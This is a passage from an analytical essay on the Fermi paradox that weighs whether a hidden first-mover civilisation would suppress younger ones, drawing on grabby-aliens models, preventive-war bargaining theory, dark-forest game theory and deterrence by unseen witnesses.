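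Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. Hard steps that succeed in time should be spread roughly evenly over the period available, which on Earth is about 5.4 billion years. Earth should stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years, which implies about 4 steps so far. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies more than 12. They use 6 as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

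Another parameter sets how often loud civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which these civilisations begin. (Whether our date can support this estimate depends on selection effects.) The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which they infer from our not seeing any loud civilisations. If one starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light, its frontier arrives a billion years after its first light, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Observers therefore have plenty of time to see it before it arrives. At 90% of the speed of light, the gap is only about 110 million years. An empty sky is therefore much more likely if expansion is fast, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

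On these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. In the model, if n is 6 and civilisations expand at half the speed of light, half of all loud civilisations begin between 15.3 and 21.2 billion years after the Big Bang, compared with 13.8 billion years today. With those values, our descendants, if they expanded, would most likely meet another civilisation between 500 million and 2.2 billion years from now. If n is 12 and the speed is three-quarters that of light, they would most likely do so between 190 and 880 million years from now.

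The hard steps model strongly supports P1. If the chance of arrival by time t grows as tⁿ, the average gap between the first two arrivals in a region equals the average date of the first divided by n, provided the first does nothing to stop the second. If n is 6 and the first appears on average 6 billion years after the Big Bang, the average gap is a billion years. That is a thousand times longer than a ship needs to cross the Galaxy at a tenth of light speed.

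The model also gives "region" a natural meaning. A first mover would have no equal across perhaps a million galaxies, but beyond them it would eventually run into others that dominated their own regions. These distant equals give a hidden ruler its reason to hide. Hanson and colleagues do not say whether the two sides would fight at the border or settle on a peaceful boundary, and the model's results do not depend on which.

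Within the region, rivals could be scarce. Hanson and colleagues assume that loud civilisations develop out of quiet ones. They calculate that we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations per loud one. For us to expect one to be active here now, assuming that each lasts a million years, the ratio must exceed 10 million. If the true ratio is below 10,000, the first civilisation in a galaxy like ours will usually be the only one, and a ruler would have to cover many galaxies to find others to suppress.

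These figures do not transfer directly to a hidden ruler, and Hanson and colleagues say that their assumptions reject the zoo hypothesis. They infer fast expansion from the empty sky only because they expect controlled space to look different. They accept that if the difference is too subtle for us to have noticed, we cannot tell from the sky how fast anyone is expanding, and they suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders. The quiet expansion that Ivliev expects would weaken the inference in the same way. But Hanson's model still depends on the assumption that we would know if we were inside someone's territory, which would be false under a hidden ruler. If we might be living in such a territory without knowing it, we cannot treat our date as a sample of the dates at which loud civilisations begin in empty space, so the estimate of how common they are loses its basis.

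Kipping's model of spreading waves, which drops the hard steps and assumes a constant rate, has a similar gap. At close to the speed of light, one wave starting per billion galaxies is enough to fill half the universe, so such waves must be extremely rare. This limit applies only to waves that remove observers from the space they cover. A ruler that lets young species develop would escape it, so hidden rulers could be much more common than loud civilisations.

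In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) think there may be no hard steps at all. On this view, each development had to wait until the environment could support it, for example until there was enough oxygen for animals, and then had a good chance of happening. They accept that the pattern on Earth looks right for the hard-steps model. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest interval is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the model.

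If Mills and colleagues are right, P1 loses some of its support. Geology would determine when civilisations appear, so planets of similar age would tend to produce them at similar times. There would also be more civilisations, which makes the crowded cases in the table relevant again. A long lead would still be possible, because stars formed over billions of years, but only if the first suitable planets formed well before the rest.

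Kipping has separately objected that Hanson's model assumes the same number of hard steps on every world. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that steps differ so much in difficulty that one number is probably far more likely than any other. That is a fair defence of the simplification, but it does not help if there are no hard steps.

### Whether a lead in time is a lead in power

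A civilisation that is 5 million years older than its rival may be no stronger, depending on whether technology can keep improving forever. Suppose technology has a ceiling, set by physical limits such as the speed of light and the energy stored in matter, and a civilisation reaches it 100,000 years after its first voyage to another star. The newcomer's machines will be worse than the leader's for those 100,000 years and just as good afterwards, whether the leader is 200,000 or 5 million years older. If there is no ceiling and both keep improving at the same rate, the newcomer never catches up and the oldest civilisation keeps winning.

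A ceiling on technology is controversial as an explanation for the silent sky. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) considers whether the universe could be full of civilisations that all hit a universal limit before becoming conspicuous, and calls this a "strong, contrived and unfounded assumption". That is a reasonable verdict on a low ceiling, which would have to stop every species before it could do anything we would notice, and would also rule out a first mover. A high ceiling, far above our level but still finite, is much easier to believe. Hanson and colleagues come close to assuming one when they give all loud civilisations the same expansion speed, because they expect competition and basic constraints to push them towards it.

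Even at the technological ceiling, an older civilisation has more territory. If its machines are already in place around every star, it can bring in ships from anywhere within 1,000 light-years within 10,000 years, travelling at a tenth of light speed. That region contains roughly ten million stars, compared with the newcomer's one. Whether a fleet drawn from it could overcome a well-defended system depends on the balance between attack and defence.

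This advantage lasts only if the newcomer stays confined. If two civilisations have equal technology and each spreads freely through its own part of space, their volumes grow as the cube of time. One that starts 5 million years earlier holds eight times as much space when the younger has been expanding for 5 million years, a third more after 50 million, and about 3% more after 500 million. The same calculation applies to two rulers that meet at a distant border after a billion years. Unless technology can improve without limit, a head start of a few million years will hardly matter between them.

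A leader that expects technology to improve without limit can leave newcomers alone, because it will always be able to defeat them later. If it expects technology to reach a ceiling, it knows that any newcomer with room to grow will eventually be its equal and will be easiest to stop at the beginning.

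## Why a leader might stop rivals before they grow strong

The leader needs a reason to stop a newcomer at all, even if the beginning is the easiest time to do it. Even the winner of a one-sided war loses something, and the newcomer might prefer to make a deal. P2 is true only if acting early is better for the leader than the best peace it could expect. Political scientists have studied the same choice among states under the name "preventive war", an attack made now because the attacker expects its target to be stronger later.

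### Why a peace deal may not hold

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) begins with the puzzle of why wars happen. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. The same is true of lawsuits. Suppose two people dispute $10,000, each would pay $2,000 in legal fees, and the claimant has a 60% chance of winning. Any settlement between $4,000 and $8,000 is better for both than going to court.

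Nobody enforces deals between states or civilisations the way a court enforces a legal settlement, so each side has to ask whether the other will still want to keep its word years later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It is worst when one side is growing, because that side cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength.

A small example shows when this leads to war. Suppose a leader and a newcomer have a prize worth 1, such as the use of the stars around them, to divide in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes. The leader would win a war in the first period with chance p and a war in the second with chance q, and either war would reduce each side's payoff by c.

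Attacking now is worth 2p − c to the leader. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the newcomer could fight and expect 1 − q − c, so it will refuse any split that gives it less. The leader can then keep at most q + c, and waiting is worth at most 1 + q + c. It attacks if

2p − c > 1 + q + c

which is the same as p − q > (1 − p) + 2c. The leader's chance of winning has to fall by more than its present chance of losing plus the cost of the war to both sides.

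Suppose the leader is 99% sure to win now and war costs each side 0.1. Attacking now is worth 1.88 to the leader. If it would have only a 10% chance of winning later, waiting is worth at most 1.2, so it attacks. If it would still have a 90% chance, waiting is worth up to 2.0, so it leaves the newcomer alone. The break-even point is a 78% chance of winning later.

When the later chance is 10%, both sides lose by fighting. The newcomer's expected payoff from the war is −0.08, so it would promise the leader 1.9 of the total prize of 2 and keep 0.1. But keeping that promise would leave it with only 0.1 of the second prize when it could expect 0.8 by fighting. It would break the promise, and the leader knows this in advance.

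The formula makes the assumption most favourable to peace, which is that the leader sets the terms in the second period. In Fearon's model, the growing side sets the terms and offers the leader just enough to make fighting not worthwhile, so the leader keeps only q − c of the second prize.

| Leader's chance of winning later | Attack now | Wait, if the leader names the later terms | Wait, if the newcomer names them |
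|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 1.88 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

If the newcomer will name the terms, the leader attacks even when it would still have a 90% chance of winning later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition behind cases like this. Bargaining is bound to fail when the amount the growing side could secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 0.2. The amount the newcomer could secure by force rises by 0.88 if the leader's later chance is 10%, but by only 0.08 if it is 90%.

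Powell also showed that it makes no difference if the prize cannot be split, because the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage. But a newcomer that had a 1 in 100 chance in the draw and lost would have little reason to accept the result once it became the stronger side.

### What this means for a first mover

A leader might stop a newcomer even if it never expects the newcomer to attack. As Fearon put it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown. In Liu's novels civilisations strike because they cannot tell who is friendly, but in Fearon's model war happens even though each side understands the other perfectly. A first mover could study a young species for a million years, conclude that it was honest and peaceful, and still expect to lose territory to it.

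The argument is stronger for a civilisation that thinks far ahead. Fearon extended his model to an endless series of periods. Suppose the leader values each period 1% less than the one before, and would lose the equivalent of ten periods' worth of the whole prize by fighting a war. If the newcomer has a 1% chance of winning now, the leader attacks as soon as it expects that chance to rise above about 1.1%, because even a very large loss is small when spread over such a long future. Powell's version, in which fighting permanently destroys part of the prize, gives less extreme results. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake, a patient leader attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 11 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, no fall is large enough to make the leader attack. A civilisation with millions of stars would lose very little by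 wrecking one young planet, unless it valued the planet's inhabitants.

Powell's condition also depends on speed, since a slow enough rise never produces a large shift in power within one period. A period could be very long between stars. A leader with machines in orbit around the newcomer's star could reconsider every year. If its nearest ships were 100 light-years away and travelled at a tenth of light speed, it would have to judge the newcomer by what it might become in the thousand years before they arrived.

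Whether the leader's chances would fall far enough depends on whether technology has a ceiling. The leader stays in the first row of the table if there is no ceiling, but ends up in the third row or worse if there is one.

The leader might not be able to let the newcomer have a few stars and then stop its expansion. Fearon describes a similar problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Fearon adds that war follows only when even the smallest possible concession changes the balance sharply, since otherwise the two sides could adjust in small steps. A star system is a very large concession. A single attack can destroy a species on one planet but probably not a species in two systems, so the step from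 one star to two may matter more than any later one.

P2 also requires that one mature civilisation could conquer another, which the two-period example assumes by having one side win. If defence beats attack between advanced civilisations, P2 is weak, because a mature newcomer could hold its own stars but could not take the leader's. The leader would lose only the space the newcomer had settled, which is a much smaller loss than q = 0.1 implies. The leader can easily destroy a young species because it is young, but that doesn't show how two mature civilisations would fare against each other.

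The historical record gives the theory some support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a general war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. But Fearon doubts that this fear produced the war by itself, and thinks it mainly made them more willing to gamble. After 1945 many Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal, but their government did not.

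### Fear of being struck first

Leaders may also attack because they fear being attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in 1960 as "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, an armed householder comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar might, and the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to think this.

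Game theorists call such a situation a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria. If each side expects the other to hold back, both hold back, and if each expects the other to shoot, both shoot. Risk dominance is one way to predict which equilibrium people will end up in. In the risk-dominant equilibrium, each side makes the choice that would be better for it if the other side were equally likely to hold back or shoot. This equilibrium can be much worse for everybody than the other one.

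Experts disagree about how serious this danger is. Powell has argued that rational opponents would not talk themselves into war by this route, and Fearon thinks that two states could usually solve the problem by communicating. The philosophers Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis argued in "A Game of Stars" (2018) that a first contact would lack this communication. Two species with no common history might never learn to translate each other's messages, and any sufficiently advanced civilisation could probably build weapons able to destroy a world. According to Dam's summary in *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), they applied a two-player game of the Cold War, in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, to humanity and an alien civilisation. On that reasoning we should strike first, although they added that this conclusion "might be premature".

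The game is a poor fit for a hidden leader. Its two players can each destroy the other, whereas a leader that finds a species with steam engines is in no danger of a surprise attack. Fear of such an attack applies mainly if the leader finds the newcomer late or is unsure how advanced it is.

### Why Liu's axioms are not enough

Changkun Ou examined how far fear alone can carry the argument. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, shows that Liu's two axioms, about survival and finite matter, do not imply that civilisations should hide or strike. He gives four cases in which both axioms hold and peace is still possible:

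- Each side can verify that the other is harmless.
- Some power punishes anyone who breaks an agreement.
- First strikes almost never succeed.
- The two sides interact often enough to punish each other's misdeeds.

Ou then adds five conditions that rule these cases out. Most of them hold only partly when one civilisation is far ahead.

| Condition Ou adds | Does it hold between a dominant leader and a newcomer? |
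|---|---|
| No authority can enforce agreements | Partly. The leader can enforce terms on the newcomer while it is weak, but nobody can enforce them on the leader. |
| Nobody can verify another's intentions | Partly. Nearby probes could learn what the newcomer wants now, but not what its descendants will want. |
| Messages and replies take very long | Only if the leader has no machines nearby. |
| Technology can leap ahead between one message and the next | Yes, until the newcomer reaches a ceiling. |
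| Striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival | Yes, if no undetected witness responds. |

Even when all five conditions hold, striking is not always the right choice. In Ou's model, two civilisations have found each other, and a strike by either succeeds with chance s. A civilisation that waits dies only if the other strikes and succeeds, so its risk is r × s, where r is the chance that the other will strike. A civilisation that strikes dies only if its strike fails and the return strike succeeds, so its risk is (1 − s) × s. If the strike itself uses negligible resources, striking is safer when r is greater than 1 − s. With weapons that work 90% of the time, a civilisation should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%, but with weapons that work 30% of the time, that chance must be above 70%.

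This rule can stop the chain of suspicion. Suppose 1% of civilisations are hostile and attack whatever happens, and peaceful ones may strike out of fear of that 1% or of each other. Nobody strikes merely because they are 1% afraid. If every peaceful civilisation has a threshold of 10%, the danger stays at 1% and the chain stops at the first step. If each were instead exactly as likely to strike as it was afraid, the estimated danger would climb to 64% after a hundred steps and eventually to near certainty. If 11% were hostile, the 10% threshold would be passed and every peaceful civilisation would strike at once.

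Ou nevertheless finds that peace is fragile when weapons are good. If the two sides have slightly different information about how reliable strikes are, neither can be sure of the other's threshold, and both end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Ou proves this using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When almost nobody is hostile, striking is risk-dominant if strikes succeed more than half the time. If 20% are hostile, a success rate above 40% is enough.

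The same reasoning applies to unequal opponents. If the leader's strikes work 99% of the time, its threshold is 1%, however good the newcomer's weapons are, as long as the leader gives up little by striking compared with what it could lose. Ou's model therefore supports P2 better when the attacker is far ahead than when the two sides are equals, provided the newcomer will be able to do real harm later.

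A second formal version, Kwan Hong Tan's two-player model of September 2026, makes the role of belief explicit. As Dam reports it, a civilisation that detects another strikes if it puts the probability that the other is a threat at C/D or higher. Rules of this form are common in decision theory. If C is the loss from striking and D is the loss that a strike would prevent, striking is worthwhile when the probability of a threat times D is at least C. If D is a thousand times C, the leader should strike even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the newcomer will turn out dangerous. If its estimates were accurate, striking at those odds would destroy, on average, 999 harmless civilisations for every dangerous one.

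This result is alarming, but it depends on a ratio that nobody can estimate. C includes everything the leader would lose by striking, such as whatever it might have learned from the newcomer and any moral value it places on the newcomer's survival. Tan's model also leaves out third parties, and C could be very large if an undetected witness might punish the attack.

### A simulation of being overtaken

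Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested the idea with simulated civilisations. In a Hobbesian trap, one side attacks only because it fears that the other will. Each civilisation has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. A higher level lets it see and attack over a greater distance, and above about 0.96 it can reach the whole simulated universe.

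At each step the program picks one civilisation at random, and that civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack within range always succeeds if the target is weaker. A successful attack sends the target back to the beginning and takes 1 point from it. Hiding makes a civilisation look less advanced than it is. Kuusela and Roy varied the penalty for attacking, which they think of as mainly moral, because the weapon would probably take few resources by comparison. They call a civilisation selfish if it loses nothing by attacking and weakly universalist if it loses 0.1 points, a tenth of what it would lose by its own destruction.

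The civilisations also differ in how they think about each other. A level 1 civilisation assumes that others act at random. A level 2 civilisation assumes that others are at level 1, so it has beliefs about what the others believe.

When attacks brought a small reward, about half of all actions in the simulation were attacks. Kuusela and Roy explain that one civilisation usually became dominant and attacked the other on each of its turns. When attacks carried a penalty, they were rare. When attacks brought neither a reward nor a penalty, the dominant civilisation attacked on about half of its turns, which Kuusela and Roy attribute to indifference. These attacks kept its rival so weak that another attack made no difference over the period the dominant civilisation could plan for.

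The experiment most relevant to P2 has a strong civilisation and a weaker one that may soon overtake it. A selfish strong civilisation always attacked, at both levels of reasoning and whatever it thought the weaker one believed. At level 1, a weakly universalist one attacked more often the surer it was that the other would overtake it, but at level 2 it never attacked. A level 1 civilisation thinks its rival acts at random and so might attack at any moment once the rival is ahead. A level 2 civilisation realises that a rival with the same values would gain nothing by using resources to attack a civilisation that was no longer a threat.

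When the strong civilisation knew what its rival valued, thinking about the rival's reasoning brought peace. Kuusela and Roy then made it unsure of those values, with a 50% chance that the rival was selfish. It attacked in 14% to 23% of runs when it was most confident that the rival would overtake it, and never when it thought this unlikely. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points either way, so we can't tell much from the simulation about how often such attacks would happen. The pattern is still plausible, because a selfish rival that got ahead would be dangerous in this model.

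The simulated civilisations have perfect weapons, know where everyone is and cannot talk to each other. Each of these assumptions makes attacking more attractive than it might really be. But the civilisations want only to survive and have nothing to divide, so the leader has no reason to fear an unfavourable peace. Adding a prize like the one in the two-period example would probably make even a level 2 leader more inclined to attack.

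Only the weaker civilisation had a reason to hide, and it did so in 31% to 50% of runs when it was unsure of the strong one's motives. This is the reverse of the hidden ruler, in which the strongest party hides.

### Whether the two sides could make a deal

One objection to preventive war is that a newcomer would rather accept limits than die. Fearon points out that a growing state can have good reason to give away or restrict the sources of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. In the nineteenth century, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why growing states do not always make such concessions, and gives demilitarised zones as an example of states limiting their own ability to attack. A young civilisation could similarly agree to stay within its own star system and allow inspections.

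Such a deal could work for as long as the leader can enforce it. But the newcomer's strength might come from knowledge, which is hard to give up or inspect. A species cannot easily prove that none of its laboratories is working on a faster ship. The agreement would also have to bind descendants who had no part in making it. An attack is therefore unnecessary if the leader can monitor the newcomer well and indefinitely, but that would be difficult.

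A hidden leader also cannot propose a treaty, inspect anything openly or threaten to punish cheating without revealing that it exists. A newcomer that knows nothing of the leader has no reason to restrain itself. Concealment therefore removes the easiest way of keeping the peace and leaves the leader to act alone.

### Trade and scruples

A newcomer might also be worth more to the leader alive than dead. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any advanced civilisation would pursue self-preservation and resources, whatever its ultimate goals. These aims could conflict if destroying the newcomer made the leader safer but lost it something it could not get elsewhere. That might be new science, art or a different way of thinking, but not raw materials, which the leader could get from the many uninhabited stars.

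In the two-period example, a leader with a 10% chance of winning later gains 0.68 by attacking now instead of waiting. To prevent the attack, the newcomer's survival would have to be worth more than that to the leader, about a third of everything the two sides are dividing. If the later chance is 70%, the gain is only 0.08, and a modest amount of trade would be enough to prevent war, but trade is unlikely to do so when the leader expects to lose nearly everything by waiting.

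Ou leaves trade out almost entirely by assuming that no benefit of cooperation could make up for a risk to survival. This follows Liu's axiom that survival comes first, but few real agents behave like that. People drive to restaurants although they could die on the way. A civilisation that would accept no risk for any gain would also have to worry about the dangers of attacking, including the chance that somebody would see the attack.

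Moral restraint, like trade, adds to what a leader loses by attacking. In the example, a leader that would feel the destruction of another species as a loss of more than 0.68 leaves it alone. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith objects to the whole line of thought. He thinks the game theory fails, and notes that the hypothesis warns us about murderous aliens but also makes it rational for us to become murderous ourselves.

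P2 requires only the first mover to be this ruthless, and nobody knows how likely that is. A species that cooperates well enough to reach the stars may have strong scruples, but those scruples may not extend to other species, and the first mover's descendants would have to keep them for millions of years.

### Capping a rival instead of killing it

The arguments for acting early all concern the newcomer's future strength, so they support anything that stops it from becoming strong. The leader could kill the newcomer or limit its growth, for example by sabotaging its starships or keeping it from certain discoveries.

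In the two-period example, attacking is worth 1.88 to the leader rather than 2, because the war has a cost of 0.1 and the leader has a small chance of losing it. A newcomer whose strength never grew would have nothing to gain by fighting, so the leader could keep both prizes, worth 2, minus the cost of the cap. A cap that always works is therefore better than attacking if it costs less than 0.12. If the cap fails, the leader ends up with at most 1.2, so even a free cap is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below 15%. For a cap that costs 0.05, the limit is about 9%.

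Trade and moral scruples both give a leader reason to cap a rival's growth rather than destroy it. The leader could still learn from a capped species, although that species would probably have less to teach than one left to grow freely. A civilisation that could not bring itself to commit genocide might find it much easier to sabotage another species' rockets.

The main disadvantage of a cap is that the leader has to maintain it for as long as the capped species exists, whereas it only has to kill a species once. If the cap had a 1% chance of failing in any thousand years, it would almost certainly fail within a million. A failure need not be a disaster if the leader notices in time and restores the cap, or can still destroy the species.

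Capping also suits a hidden ruler better than killing in one respect, because the newcomer may never realise that anyone is interfering. A species that keeps failing to build a working starship could reasonably blame poor engineering or the laws of physics.

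## Why striking is risky when unseen others may be watching

A newcomer may never work out who is wrecking its starships, but another civilisation might. The usual case for acting early includes only the leader and the newcomer. It leaves out witnesses, which are civilisations that the attacker has not detected and that may see its attack and respond. No first mover can be sure that there are none, because an older power that kept quiet would look just like empty space. This objection to P2 is a particular problem for the hidden ruler argument, which assumes that a great power could go unnoticed.

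### How an attack could go wrong

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) uses the Cold War to examine the question. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. In 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The argument was that if war had some chance of breaking out each year, it would happen eventually, and a later war would be worse. The Americans held back because of moral doubts and because some Soviet bombs would have got through, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

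Survivors of an attack from another star could also be dangerous, because any fast starship is a weapon. A tonne of spacecraft at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. To escape punishment, the attacker has to find every target that matters, hit them hard enough, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and have no witness who is able and willing to respond. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

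P(punished) = 1 − P(found) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness)

An attacker that is 95% sure of each of the four conditions has a 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, chance of escaping punishment and an 18.5% chance of punishment. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance of punishment is 34%. To reduce the risk to 1%, it would have to be 99.75% sure of each.

The 90% and 95% are illustrations, not estimates. To judge how much risk would deter an attacker, Korhonen uses a study that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. Even the ten largest American cities hold only about 8% of the country's population. If a threat to between 1% and 10% of a civilisation is enough to deter it, an 18.5% chance of losing everything should be more than enough.

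Distance is one reason to doubt that an attacker could be so sure. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the target sent the signals that gave it away. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years. A species that had just discovered radio could have settlements in space by then, and a few survivors might be enough to rebuild. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would reach 7 billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen mistakenly gives little more than 700), which is still very short for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

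A first mover with machines already orbiting every star avoids most of these problems, because it can see its target and strike while the target is still on one planet. If it is 99.9% sure of each step (finding, hitting and destroying the target) and 95% sure that there is no witness, its chance of punishment is 5.3%, nearly all of it from possible witnesses. Better weapons and better spying on the target cannot reduce the risk from witnesses.

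Korhonen also argues that destroying a species that could never threaten the attacker brings no extra safety, while attacking one that could might provoke retaliation. The argument does not cover a rival that is harmless now but will be dangerous later. Fearon's declining power attacks such a rival during the period when it can strike safely.

Korhonen thinks any witness is more likely than not to be an offshoot of the attacker's or the victim's own species, since advanced species are probably rare. Colonies separated by light-years would have to make their own decisions, and one that learned of an extermination might wonder whether it was next. So even the only advanced species in the Galaxy could have witnesses among its own colonies, and would find it hard to hide from them.

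The target could also be a decoy, built by a wary civilisation to look like a young species and reveal who attacks it. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who approaches a modern seaside resort, sees the sails of the pleasure boats and decides that the locals are no match for his galleon. Misjudging the target is a real worry for an attacker that has only picked up a signal from far away. It would be much harder to fool a dominant civilisation whose probes had been watching the planet since before it had animals.

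### Hunters who keep their guns down

In Liu's novel, Luo Ji concludes that a civilisation should hide and destroy any others it finds. *The Dark Forest Rule* (Yu, 2015) keeps only the advice to hide. According to Dam, who quotes the paper at length, this is because a discoverer can never rule out that a more advanced civilisation will notice its attack. If a hunter shoots a child in the forest, "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter."

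Yu advises civilisations that discover others to reduce their contact with the outside and neither eliminate nor observe the ones they find. A hidden ruler can't fully follow this advice, because it has to observe young species to know when they reach the trigger. It therefore runs some risk of being noticed even if it never attacks anyone. A civilisation that does follow the advice will do nothing while a rival overtakes it, so the advice suits a civilisation that believes it is somewhere in the middle of the ranking better than one that has good reason to think it is at the top.

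On Noahpinion, Noah Smith also accepts the case for hiding but not the case for striking. He thinks hiding makes a lot of sense in case there are killers about.

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, go further and argue that witnesses make peace likely. Jebari had earlier co-written "A Game of Stars", in which two-player reasoning pointed towards striking first. The new paper starts from the idea that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more. Roughly 10,000 target stars lie within 100 light-years. If one of them had a civilisation, and our neighbourhood is typical, about 10 million of the Galaxy's hundred billion stars would have one. Since none of these civilisations has attacked us, some mechanism may prevent attacks. If both sides assume this, neither expects the other to shoot, and the stag hunt ends in its peaceful equilibrium.

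It is reasonable to infer from one civilisation that there are many, though one example is a small sample. The further inference that some mechanism prevents attacks is weaker. Our radio signals have travelled only about a hundred light-years, so most of the Galaxy could not have heard them, and a species that had been destroyed could not observe the lack of peace. However, Earth has had life for billions of years, so anyone who wanted to attack at the first sign of life has had plenty of time.

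Jebari and Asker leave open what the mechanism is, and a hidden ruler that punished all violence would be one candidate. Their reasoning applies best to a young species that has searched little of its surroundings. A first mover that had inspected every star in its region for 5 million years, and had just found its first newcomer, would have no reason to think there were 10 million others nearby.

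### Choosing without a full list of players

The models of Powell and of Kuusela and Roy support attacking in some conditions, but they have a fixed set of players who all know about each other. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the question and found that ten have this kind of fixed set. Dam calls the alternative an open roster, in which no player can know that its list of the others is complete. Anything able to attack takes up space and is not perfectly cold, so it is detectable in principle, but no search is guaranteed to find everyone.

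In Dam's model, a civilisation that has located a neighbour can strike it at every step, cooperate with it, or do neither. The model has a first step followed by n later ones. The civilisation wants only to survive, so it compares these options by the expected number of steps it lives to begin. Unseen agents may attack it, attack the neighbour, or help it, possibly in response to its choice.

In the main example, striking looks obviously right because the neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack at every later step. The civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99% of the time, and the civilisation's strikes succeed 90% of the time.

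There are three steps, the current one and two later ones. The civilisation is certain to be alive at the start of the first and has a 0.9 chance of being alive at the start of the second. If it does nothing, the aggressor attacks during the second step, and the chance of being alive at the start of the third is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008. The total is 1.91 expected steps. If the civilisation strikes straight away, the aggressor is probably dead before it can attack. The chance of reaching the third step is then 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.73, and the total is 2.63 expected steps. Striking is therefore better by 0.722 steps if no unseen others act.

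Now suppose that unseen agents would kill the aggressor during the first step anyway, destroy the civilisation if it had struck, and protect it if it had not. Striking would then be worse, giving about 1.9 steps compared with nearly 2.8 for holding back. The civilisation's observations cannot rule this out, so it cannot know that striking is better, even against an enemy that it knows will attack.

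It can still have good reason to think so. Let w be the probability it gives to an unseen agent doing anything relevant. Striking comes out ahead, whatever else the civilisation believes about those agents, as long as (1 − w) × 0.722 is greater than w × 0.9. At w = 40% the balance is +0.07 and at 50% it is −0.09. The break-even point is 0.445. Dam proves the general formula

threshold = m / (m + a(n − 1))

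where m is the advantage of the favoured course if nobody unseen acts, a is the chance of surviving a quiet step, and a(n − 1) is the most that unseen agents could make the civilisation lose by choosing it.

| Later steps | Advantage of striking if nobody unseen acts | Most that unseen agents could make it lose | Threshold | Threshold if unseen agents never help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
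| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

If a civilisation looks two hundred steps ahead, believing there is a 4% chance that an unseen agent will act is enough to put the case for striking in doubt. This threshold assumes very generous helpers. A civilisation with a 10% chance of dying in every quiet step can gain only about seven steps of survival by killing an enemy, but a protector that made it almost immortal could give it nearly 180. If help could raise its chance of surviving a step only from 90% to 95%, the threshold would be about 30%. If nobody would help, the threshold would stay near 47% however far ahead the civilisation looked.

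Distance also matters because no reply can travel faster than light. Suppose no unseen agent is close enough for its reply to arrive before a certain step. With six later steps, the threshold is as follows.

| Earliest later step at which a reply can land | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.623 |
| 5 | 0.768 |

Dam thinks nobody can be certain of having found everyone nearby, so only the top row is safe to rely on. But a ruler that has searched its region for millions of years has good evidence, though not certainty, that the nearest witness is far away. If a step lasts 10,000 years and the nearest possible witness is 25,000 light-years away, the bottom row applies, and the ruler can accept a much larger chance that somebody will respond.

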